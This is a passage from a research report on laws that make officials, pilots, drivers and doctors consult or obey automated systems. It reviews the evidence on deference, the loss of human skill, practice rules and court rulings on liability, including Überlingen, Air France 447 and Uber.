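Judges may also reject a recommendation because they have nowhere suitable to send the defendant. Garrett and Monahan call this the treatment-resource hypothesis in *Judging Risk* (2020). Related research found that judges were more likely to divert low-risk offenders in counties that offered alternatives such as mental health treatment.

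Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones, before and after the tool was introduced, and found no overall change in how many nonviolent offenders were sent to prison or jail or for how long. Judges had become more lenient to people with the recommendation but harsher to those without it, although the lack of a recommendation was not meant as advice to be harsh. Reoffending did not clearly fall either.

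Virginia designed its separate score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for people with high scores, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape received sentences about 24% shorter on average. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made them more comfortable with leniency because they could point to it as a second opinion. Their accounts support Albright's explanation with evidence from a different state and a different kind of decision.

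Judges used the nonviolent score less over time. They diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years, but only 35% to 40% by 2017. They may have found the score unhelpful, or the effect of the early training may have faded.

### The scan rule that Medicare never enforced

In 2014 Congress passed a law on how doctors order advanced scans, such as CTs and MRIs, for patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. Before ordering a scan, doctors would have to use approved software to consult guidelines on which scan, if any, was likely to help the patient (American College of Cardiology, *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations*, 2023). They could then order the scan regardless of the result.

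The programme never got beyond a voluntary period and a testing period, according to CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a page from the agency that runs Medicare. CMS paused it indefinitely from January 2024, withdrew the regulations and stopped approving software.

The main obstacle was proving that a consultation had happened. One doctor orders a scan, but a different clinic often performs it and bills Medicare. Under the law, Medicare would not pay the clinic unless its claim included details of the first doctor's consultation, so the clinic could lose money because of someone else's omission or a copying error. APS's *2024 Update* (2024), a notice from a medical billing company, reports that CMS cited the difficulty of making this reporting work.

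Doctors had also opposed the rule for years. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program* called it burdensome, costly and duplicative. The association's members had an interest in saying so, but the agency's failure to make the rule work in almost ten years partly supports their complaint. A law can easily require someone to consult a machine, but checking that they did so requires records, which in this case would have been more trouble than the consultation.

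### Why some officials overrule and others do not

| Mandate | What an official had to do to depart from the advice | How often officials departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Change the profile, which the rules made difficult | Reportedly under 1% of cases |
| Kentucky bail | Say a few words on the phone | Roughly half of the recommendations, in the first two years |
| Virginia sentencing | Pass the ordinary guideline sentence | 56% of the recommendations |
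| Medicare scans | Order the scan anyway | Unknown, because the rule never took full effect |

The Kentucky figure is an estimate. Albright's data show that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 to 20 percentage points from about 32%, so about half were still not released this way. The American figures also include judges who did not consider the advice and would have decided the same way without it.

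Workload alone does not explain the differences. Polish clerks reportedly lacked the time to question the computer-generated profiles, but Kentucky judges had only a few minutes and still departed from the computer-generated recommendations about half the time. People in a hurry tend to do whatever takes the least effort. In Poland that meant accepting the profile, while in Kentucky a judge could keep setting money bail out of habit and add a two-word explanation.

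A duty to give reasons can discourage officials from overruling a recommendation, but only if it applies to that decision and requires more than a stock phrase. Virginia judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. The tool widened the guidelines to allow diversion, but the ordinary jail or prison sentence still complied, so a judge could apparently ignore the recommendation without writing anything. From 2009, legislators also considered compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint a judge. This gave judges no reason to divert more people, since refusing to divert also counted as compliance.

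Blame probably matters more than either. Polish clerks took personal responsibility for a profile if they changed it but could blame the computer if they accepted it, and the unemployed person could not appeal. American judges were receiving advice to be lenient, and the public punishes judges when leniency goes wrong. The score gave them some protection, but often not enough. If the Kentucky law had recommended detention, judges might have followed it far more often, because a judge who releases a defendant against such advice takes all the blame for what happens next. Judges are also more independent than clerks, so some of the contrast may come from the job rather than the design of the law.

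### Whether officials lost their own judgement

None of these studies measured how well officials could judge a case without the score, before and after they began using it. Stevenson and Doleac, who came closest, built their own prediction of reoffending and found no relation between it and judges' departures from the tool. This suggests that judges were not correcting the tool's errors about risk, although a prediction from court records can't capture what a judge learns from seeing the defendant. The study also didn't test whether the same judges had been better at estimating risk in 2001.

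To test whether judges lost skill at predicting reoffending, researchers could have given them old case files without scores, asked how likely each defendant was to reoffend, and repeated the exercise with similar files several years after the tool arrived. The judges' accuracy would still be hard to measure, because nobody knows what the people in prison would have done if they had been free. In Virginia, neither the official score nor one that researchers built explained more than 3% of the variation in reoffending, so judges probably had only modest skill to lose.

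Deskilling would be hard to detect in Kentucky, because the state has used some form of pretrial risk score since 1976 and few judges on the bench in 2011 could have learned the work without one. Virginia's judges kept deciding against the recommendation in most cases, so they had plenty of practice using their own judgement. Polish clerks are the most likely to have lost some judgement, since they almost always accepted the result. When job centres dropped the software in 2019, researchers could have compared clerks who had started work under it with longer-serving colleagues, but no such comparison seems to exist.

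## How much skill pilots lost, and the rules that require practice

Researchers have tested airline pilots without their automation far more thoroughly than judges, clerks or ships' officers. The results suggest that pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise and have more trouble keeping track of where they are and working out what has gone wrong. Aviation and nuclear regulators require people to practise, which is the most direct legal remedy for a loss of skill.

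### Hand control lasts better than navigation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a simulator, the pilots followed a route in three ways: with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and by hand with only the basic instruments. All of them had once trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments alone, but only two still practised it.

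The pilots mostly flew well by hand. On the approach with basic instruments, they stayed within 300 feet of every assigned altitude and missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in only 3 of 48 cases. They did worse in a missed approach, when the pilot gives up on landing and climbs away. Their speed was off in 12 of 32 cases without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it. Those figures come from the paper's table, but its text reverses the two conditions, apparently by mistake.

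The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. The pilots had to navigate with charts and radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Only one finished without a significant error. Seven missed, by at least two nautical miles, the point where they should have given up the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they did not check the chart often enough to see what they had to do next.

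Airline pilots seldom need to navigate this way, so that loss may do little harm. The pilots tested had more serious trouble with faulty instruments. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and made the pilot's altimeter lag. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. The researchers also blocked the airspeed sensors, the same kind of fault that began the Air France 447 accident. Fifteen pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off. Most then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

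About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers think that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the ability to do it themselves. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots, and the link could also mean that less able pilots are more easily distracted.

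Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots before, so they could not show directly that anyone had got worse. But they could compare their results with a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and two co-authors trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Those pilots had kept most of their skill at flying by hand, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

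### Recent practice matters more than experience

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 pilots from a European airline fly an approach by hand in a simulator. The airline picked them at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. The pilots then had to follow two radio beams that mark the path to the runway, in gusty wind and with cloud down to 270 feet. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, who analysed the same flights again, describe the four groups:

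| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flying hours | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Short-haul pilots followed the beams more closely than long-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flying hours or the time since flight school. Age is unlikely to explain the result, because the short-haul captains were older on average than the long-haul first officers. The aircraft might explain part of it, because the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the much heavier A340, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike.

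Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, tested the two extreme groups against the limits that pilots must meet in a licence test. The study probably included many of the same people. Seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. Both groups attended four simulator sessions a year. In their latest sessions, the first officers had practised hand flying while the captains had worked more on decision-making, so the gap may partly reflect simulator training.

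Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one British low-fare airline, so that differences between aircraft would not affect the results. They flew an approach by hand with one engine shut down and a crosswind, and then had to climb away because cloud hid the runway. Total flying hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily. The correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how steadily pilots held their speed.

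Twelve of Ebbatson's 74 measures of performance were significantly related to recent practice. About four would look significant by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But pilots who are good at hand flying may choose to do it more often. This is less of a problem for Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, because long-haul pilots make few landings whether or not they enjoy them.

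In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), an examiner graded 30 American airline pilots on five manoeuvres flown with basic instruments only, using a five-point scale where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's licence. The average grades ranged from less than 2.4 for a holding pattern to 3.2 for a takeoff. All 30 pilots had at least somewhat agreed beforehand that they could fly four of the five manoeuvres this way. Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of large long-haul aircraft and pilots of smaller aircraft, who land far more often, but with only 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, he could easily have missed one.

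Casner and colleagues are more reassuring about hand control than the other researchers, but they counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and Ebbatson measured small ones. The results are consistent, because pilots who are out of practice can fly less precisely without making a dangerous mistake on an ordinary approach. This loss of precision may matter more when an engine fails or the weather is bad.

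### Whether the law caused the loss

These studies compare pilots who had practised more with those who had practised less. They provide good evidence that lack of practice weakens skill, but they cannot show that a law caused the lack of practice. Long-haul pilots land less often because their flights are longer, whatever the rules. The researchers tested arrivals and approaches, where pilots may usually fly by hand if their airline allows it. The rule that in practice keeps the autopilot on applies at cruising altitude, and none of these studies tested hand flying there.

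Pilots' accounts link the rule to lost practice more directly. IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), based on a survey of 5,650 pilots, concludes that compulsory automation above a certain altitude prevents them from gaining hand-flying experience there. They also seldom train for that part of the flight in a simulator. But IATA blames some airlines too, for discouraging hand flying by being strict with pilots who stray from the planned path.

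To isolate the effect of the airspace rule, researchers could use a simulator to compare how well airline pilots and exempt military pilots hand-fly at 35,000 feet, although the two groups also differ in training and aircraft. Comparing pilots who learned to fly before the rule with those who learned after it would be harder, because the older pilots have more experience and many have retired.

Newer evidence has the same limits. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article from an aviation training publisher, describes flight data from one airline. After switching off the autopilot on approach, 25% to 30% of its pilots made large rudder movements, which a well-flown approach should not need. The data come from real flights, but without figures from earlier years they don't show whether pilots had become less skilled.

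### What the regulator did not know

Congress asked the US Department of Transportation's inspector general to examine how well the FAA supervised pilots' use of automation, which led to the report *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The auditors interviewed managers at nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016).

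The auditors found that the FAA had no adequate way to assess whether pilots could monitor the automation and fly by hand. Gan and Gan (2026), summarizing the audit in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that the agency was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. It did have an estimate, quoted in AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016), that crews use automation for 90% of flight time. But that average could mean that every pilot flies a little by hand or that some hardly ever do, and only the second would be alarming.

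The inspector general recommended new guidance and standards, but the FAA's later advice on hand flying is not binding. Airlines don't always know more than the regulator did about how well their own pilots can fly by hand. In the survey of just over 20 airlines that Halldale reports, 30% admitted that their knowledge of this was limited.

### Stall training after the Colgan crash

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The autopilot was on, and the crew did not notice that the aircraft was getting too slow. When the stall warning shook the control column, the autopilot disconnected. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled back. A safety device then pushed the column forward, and he pulled against that too. The National Transportation Safety Board named his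 response to the warning as the probable cause.

In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require better training. The resulting rule, section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations, gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. Pilots must practise these tasks in an advanced simulator:

- flying slowly by hand
- flying by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable
- flying departures and arrivals by hand on instruments
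- recovering from an upset, in which the aircraft has pitched or rolled far beyond its normal range
- recovering from a full stall, and from the action of the device that pushes the column forward
- recovering from a bounced landing

Pilots must repeat the training every two years, except the part on bounced landings, which they must repeat every three. Before the rule, pilots usually practised only up to the first warning of a stall. The training requires pilots to fly by hand and now includes the airspeed fault that caused Casner's pilots so much trouble.

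Training in particular faults may not prepare pilots for others. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose airlines had trained them to deal with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than other pilots, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures. Two years is also a long gap, given that Ebbatson linked skill to practice in the past month. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey that Halldale reports, calls upset training only a partial solution because poor hand flying is one reason pilots need that training.

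Accident figures can't show whether the rule has worked. No American passenger airliner crashed after a stall in the ten years between the Colgan accident and the deadline, so even a perfect record since then would prove little. A better test would be to surprise pilots with a stall in a simulator before and after their airline introduced the training.

The 2010 law also led to a requirement that airline first officers normally have 1,500 flying hours. Both Colgan pilots already had more than that. Ebbatson's results and those of Haslbeck and Hoermann also give reason to doubt that total hours are a good measure of hand-flying skill. However, their subjects were working airline pilots, most with thousands of hours, so the results provide little evidence of how much a beginner gains from the first 1,500.

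### Three landings in 90 days

Another American rule, section 121.439, requires an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A pilot who has not must make three more under supervision, and may use a simulator.

The American minimum is low. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged between 2.4 and 3.5 landings a month, or roughly 7 to 10 in 90 days. Most would have met it easily, yet they flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots. The rule also doesn't specify how much of each approach the pilot must fly by hand, so a pilot could leave the autopilot on until shortly before touchdown every time and still comply.

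The rule also doesn't focus on the skills that fade fastest. It makes pilots repeat takeoffs and landings, which mainly exercise hand control, but Casner's pilots had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis. American rules for private flying take more account of this difference. Casner and colleagues point out that a pilot is allowed to fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but not on instruments after six months.

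*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), an FAA-funded study, comes closest to testing the 90-day rule. It compared eight pilots who met the requirement with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. The pilots flew seven scenarios in an A320 or Boeing 737 simulator. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight management computer work seemed especially likely to fade. Pilots who had been away longest also gathered and combined information slightly less often.

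The researchers concluded that time away was not the only cause. The study cannot show whether 90 days is the right limit, because it had eight pilots in each group, covered two types of aircraft and included nobody who had been away for between three and six months. It also focused on thinking skills, so it provides little evidence on whether three landings maintain manual flying skills.

### Shifts in a nuclear control room

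American nuclear power rules require more practice. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duty.

These shifts count only if the person does the operator's job, but a reactor usually runs steadily for months, so an operator could work every required shift without seeing an emergency. The shifts keep operators familiar with the plant and its current condition, which Bainbridge thought they needed to take over from the automation, but provide almost no practice in handling rare faults.

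A separate rule requires reactor operators to practise certain abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, and to pass an annual operating test. Gan and Gan present these requirements as an example of a legal minimum for practice, but cite no evidence of how much the requirements improve operators' performance. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to provide such evidence. Researchers could compare operators' test results with the number of shifts they had worked, as Ebbatson did with pilots' recent approaches.

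### Counting practice and testing skill

A regulator can easily count the landings or shifts someone has completed, but that count does not measure how well the person performed. Tests measure performance directly, though usually only against a minimum standard. All 66 pilots in Ebbatson's experiment had passed their annual licence check just before it, yet an examiner rated the hand flying of 22% of them as tolerable but not an example for others to follow.

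Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that a pilot will perform as well months later, when an autopilot fails without warning. If skill depends on the past few weeks of practice, an annual test will miss much of how it varies during the year. Regular practice can help maintain skill between tests, and the tests can show whether the practice was enough. The nuclear rules are stronger than the 90-day landing rule because they require both practice and tests. Airlines also test their pilots regularly, but the landings they require need not include much hand flying.

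Regulators could require pilots to fly a minimum number of approaches by hand each month, since Ebbatson found that the number flown was related to performance. His study does not show how many would be enough. His pilots averaged three a month, and the most active flew ten. A fixed minimum might also lead pilots to fly by hand in bad weather or heavy traffic to meet a deadline, unless they could make up the shortfall in a simulator.

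Airlines could instead use the data that their aircraft already record to see how well each pilot flies by hand. IATA recommends this, provided that airlines do not use the data to punish pilots. Some pilots avoid hand flying for fear that the monitoring system will flag their mistakes, according to comments in the survey that Halldale reports. If airlines discipline pilots for small errors that the data reveal, pilots could end up flying by hand even less than before.

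## Who is liable when the machine or the human is wrong

A pilot or driver who follows a machine because the law requires it may still be taken to court after an accident, and so may the employer, the manufacturer or the state. Prosecutors can charge a person, and in some countries a company, with causing death through carelessness. Victims can sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. They can also sue a manufacturer for selling a defective product, often without having to prove carelessness.

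### When a person followed the machine

Courts have rarely had to decide whether someone was wrong to follow a machine. In New Jersey, judges receive a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant. A mother sued the foundation that developed the score after a released man allegedly killed her son. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the score was not a "product" under the state's product liability law, because it was not a physical object and was not sold commercially. American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, so she could not sue the judge either.

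Investors who lose money because of a trading halt have a similar problem. American exchanges regulate their own markets under the SEC's supervision, and courts give them absolute immunity from damages claims for that work. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), another federal appeals court applied this immunity to Nasdaq, which had halted trading in one company's shares and later cancelled some trades, even though the investors alleged fraud. The immunity does not cover everything an exchange does. Nasdaq's software failed when Facebook's shares began trading in 2012, and a judge allowed claims about the software's design and testing to proceed. Investors therefore probably have no claim for losses caused by a badly chosen trigger, but may have one for losses caused by a computer fault.

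A pilot who follows a wrong resolution advisory should have a strong defence in Europe, because the law requires pilots to follow advisories unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller is not responsible for separating the aircraft during the manoeuvre. Victims would therefore have to seek compensation mainly from the equipment's manufacturer.

### When a person overruled the machine

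The Tupolev crew that descended against its advisory over Überlingen died in the collision. Courts had to decide how far other people and organisations were responsible.

In July 2006 a court in Constance ruled that Germany was liable to Bashkirian Airlines, the crew's employer. Germany had left control of the airspace to Skyguide, a Swiss company, but had never validly transferred the task, so it could not pass the liability on to Skyguide, Business Recorder reported. The airline wanted €2.6 million, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision*. The two sides settled in 2013, before the courts had finally resolved the legal questions, according to the aviation site Travel Radar. The ruling was about who is liable for a controller's mistakes, so it gives little guidance on a pilot's duty to obey a machine.

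A Swiss criminal court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide in 2007. It gave three managers suspended prison sentences, fined the fourth defendant, and acquitted four others. The controller on duty never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in 2004.

In a similar case in Japan in January 2001, a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. That aircraft's collision-avoidance system issued an advisory to climb, but the captain followed the controller. The other crew followed their own system's advisory to descend. The aircraft narrowly missed each other and everyone survived, but the captain's last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

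Prosecutors charged the trainee and his supervisor but not the captain. A Tokyo court acquitted both controllers in 2006, an appeal court convicted them in 2008, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld their suspended prison sentences in 2010. The Supreme Court held that the captain's decision to follow the controller did not break the causal link between the wrong instruction and the injuries. At the time, the rules did not make clear which instruction pilots should follow.

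A captain who did the same today would be in a weaker position. The international rules changed in 2003, so a pilot who manoeuvres against an advisory now breaks a clear rule, and a controller's lawyers could argue that this was the real cause of the accident. The duty to obey also protects pilots who follow the advisory. No court seems to have tested this yet in a comparable case.

### When the machine failed and the crew could not cope

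French courts can convict a company of involuntary manslaughter even if its carelessness contributed to the deaths only indirectly. Air France and Airbus stood trial over the loss of flight 447.

In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France. It found that they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, summary, 2026), which is less than €1,000 for each person who died.

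The court found four faults by Airbus, which it lists in *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026):

- The cockpit display did not tell the crew the cause of the failure in its first seconds.
- Airbus had not yet introduced its procedure for recovering from a stall. Experts believed that the crew could still have saved the aircraft at 35,000 feet.
- The company classed the loss of airspeed readings as "major" instead of "dangerous". The higher rating would have allowed EASA to order changes in training and would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded.
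- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about ice in the probes, which delayed decisions about training.

Air France was at fault because its training was missing or unsuitable, and because it had not learned enough from its crews, several of which had experienced the same failure in 2008 and 2009.

The airline was convicted of a crime even though its training had met the legal requirements. The published findings do not mention the airspace rule that keeps autopilots on at cruising altitude, but they suggest that an airline must prepare its pilots for a known failure at that altitude, even if no regulation requires it.

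The defence argued that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash. The court rejected this and called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The court's published findings are more measured and describe each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the crash.

Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law. *AF447 Flight* (Airbus, 2026) noted that the decision contradicted both the investigating judges' 2019 dismissal of the case and the prosecutors' position at the first trial. Causation is the hard question, because nobody can know what better-trained pilots would have done. None of the aircraft in the BEA's thirteen earlier cases stalled, which helps the companies somewhat but doesn't show that this crew would have crashed even with better training.

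### When the manufacturer did what the law required

Relatives of 30 people on the Tupolev sued in Barcelona against Honeywell and ACSS, the American manufacturers of the collision-avoidance equipment. A lower court blamed the companies for the system's failure to reverse its advisories and for poor instructions to pilots. Spain's Supreme Court upheld only part of that ruling in *Sentencia 649/2014* (Tribunal Supremo, 2015).

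The court cleared the manufacturers of liability for the design because aviation authorities had approved it and the companies could not change it without permission. Emanuilov (2017) explains in *Autonomous Systems in Aviation* that better software was available, but the companies could not install it because the mandatory standard prescribed particular algorithms. The manufacturers were still liable for inadequate instructions and warnings.

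The manufacturers could not escape liability by blaming the people who had put the aircraft on a collision course, because collision-avoidance equipment exists to protect passengers from such mistakes. The court reasoned that if a defect stops a safety device from working, the manufacturer is liable for the harm the device should have prevented.

Swiss air traffic control's share of the blame reduced the damages that one manufacturer, ACSS, had to pay. The court applied the law of the American state where each manufacturer had its main office. Under Arizona law, which applied to ACSS, defendants pay only for their own share of the fault, so the court halved the company's damages. New Jersey law, which applied to Honeywell, did not allow a reduction for the fault of someone outside the lawsuit.

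If a manufacturer is excused because the law prescribed its design, nobody may be liable when that design is bad. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that victims could not sue the government over the way the FAA had certified aircraft. Emanuilov notes that European courts hold EU institutions liable only for sufficiently serious breaches of the law. But the manufacturer's defence is narrow in Europe. Most regulations set a minimum and let manufacturers choose how to meet it, so compliance seldom causes a defect. For example, a carmaker that chose the beeping version of intelligent speed assistance would struggle to argue that the law had forced it to.

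Under US federal vehicle safety law, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability under state law. But federal law can still override, or preempt, a state claim that would obstruct the purpose of a federal standard.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. The federal standard had let manufacturers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints, and at first required such restraints in only some cars. The Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four. It found that the government had wanted a mixture of devices, introduced gradually, partly to avoid another public backlash like the one against the seat-belt interlock. Manufacturers would lose their choice of device if juries could penalise them for leaving out airbags.

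In a similar case, *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a passenger died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. The federal standard had let manufacturers choose between that and a belt with a shoulder strap. This time the Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, because preserving that choice was not an important aim of the standard. The government had offered the choice mainly because shoulder belts for those seats seemed too expensive.

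NHTSA discussed *Geier* when it issued its stability-control rule, and a trial lawyers' association objected because it feared the agency was claiming the rule blocked lawsuits. In 2008 the agency replied that it had found no conflict between the rule and state law, but could not rule out a future one, which courts would have to decide. An injured person can therefore probably sue over badly designed stability control even if the car passed the federal test.

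The outcome of a claim that the car should not have had an off switch would be harder to predict. NHTSA left that choice to manufacturers partly for safety reasons, which makes the case look more like *Geier*. The law should be clearer for automatic emergency braking once Standard No. 127 takes effect. A driver could hardly win damages for the lack of a switch that federal law prohibited. The driver could still argue that the system braked for no reason, because the standard does not require false braking.

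### Whether the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the operator closest to an automated system, even one who had little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, in her account, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples was Air France 447, which she wrote about before either verdict in the case.

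A clearer example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television programme. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, which settled with the family. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Htin calls her a "liability sponge" in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* and argues that people asked to watch a reliable machine inevitably lose attention. She was still partly to blame, because she chose to watch television when her job was to monitor the road.

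| Accident | Person at the controls | Other individuals | Companies and the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2001 | Captain not charged | Two controllers convicted | None convicted |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Tupolev crew died | Four Skyguide employees convicted | Courts held Germany and two manufacturers liable |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Crew died | None convicted | Airline and manufacturer convicted; Airbus announced an appeal |
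| Uber, 2018 | Safety driver pleaded guilty | None charged | Uber settled with the family |

These outcomes support Elish only in part. Courts held companies or the state responsible after both fatal air accidents, and the Swiss court convicted managers for organisational failings. France's airline pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the Air France verdict for refusing to blame the pilots alone. But the pilots had died and could not be tried. In Japan and Arizona, where the people closest to the accident survived, criminal courts convicted individuals but no companies.

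The Japanese controllers don't fit Elish's idea well, because they had real control and gave or failed to correct a wrong instruction. The captain, who was closer to the machine, was not prosecuted. National law also affects who is charged, since Japanese prosecutors cannot charge a company with causing injury through negligence, while French prosecutors can. Civil lawsuits tend to target whoever has money, so a company may pay the victims while an employee gets the criminal record. Four well-known accidents are too few to show what usually happens, and legal outcomes don't measure public blame, which was a large part of what Elish described.

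### Whether the law could make doctors defer

No statute generally orders doctors to follow an AI diagnosis. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that negligence law could have the same effect. A doctor has to provide the care that a competent doctor would. Once a program is clearly better than people at diagnosing a disease, a doctor who ignores it and makes a mistake will be hard to defend.

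An American test for negligence, the Hand formula, shows how this could happen. Someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose an AI reading of a scan costs $20 and prevents one missed cancer in every 1,000 scans, and a missed cancer causes a loss of $300,000. The expected saving is $300 a scan, so a hospital that doesn't use the program looks negligent. If a doctor's additional reading costs $100 and catches only one more cancer in every 10,000 scans, it saves an expected $30 a scan, so the hospital can stop paying for it without being negligent.

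Neither calculation includes the value of keeping doctors in practice, most of which would go to future patients. Froomkin and his co-authors fear that hospitals would gradually stop employing people who could do the work. Fewer doctors would then be able to spot the program's mistakes or recognise something new, and developers would have fewer human diagnoses to train better programs on. They suggest changing the law to require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis.

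One reply is that malpractice law usually changes slowly. Courts mostly compare a doctor with other doctors, so the safest course legally is to provide the usual treatment, whatever the program recommends. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that current law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This describes the present well, but it doesn't rule out the longer-term danger, because using the program can become part of the usual treatment. A court can also find a whole profession's usual practice inadequate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that could have received a storm warning, although few owners provided them.

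Juries may also treat deference more favourably than legal doctrine suggests. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more favourable to a doctor who had accepted the advice than to one who had rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, they showed no similar preference for a doctor who had rejected it. Participants read short scenarios without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury discussion, so real verdicts could differ.

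Employers may have their own reasons to preserve skill. According to research that Singh and colleagues cite, some institutions make doctors handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they can use it, or commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. In Singh and colleagues' model, employers who compete for mobile workers may give them more practice, but only if workers strongly favor jobs that build valuable skills. Otherwise, mobility makes employers invest less in workers' skills, since a trained worker can leave.

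Negligence law can also encourage organizations to preserve human skill. The French court convicted Air France partly because the airline had not prepared its pilots for a failure it knew about. A hospital that let its doctors lose the ability to work without a program could face a similar argument when the program failed. For that argument to protect skill, courts would need evidence that the doctors' ability had declined and that the decline had harmed the patient, and this evidence would have to be better than the disputed colonoscopy study.

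### New rules for manufacturers and users

A new European product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left some doubt about whether software on its own counted as a product. The new one expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

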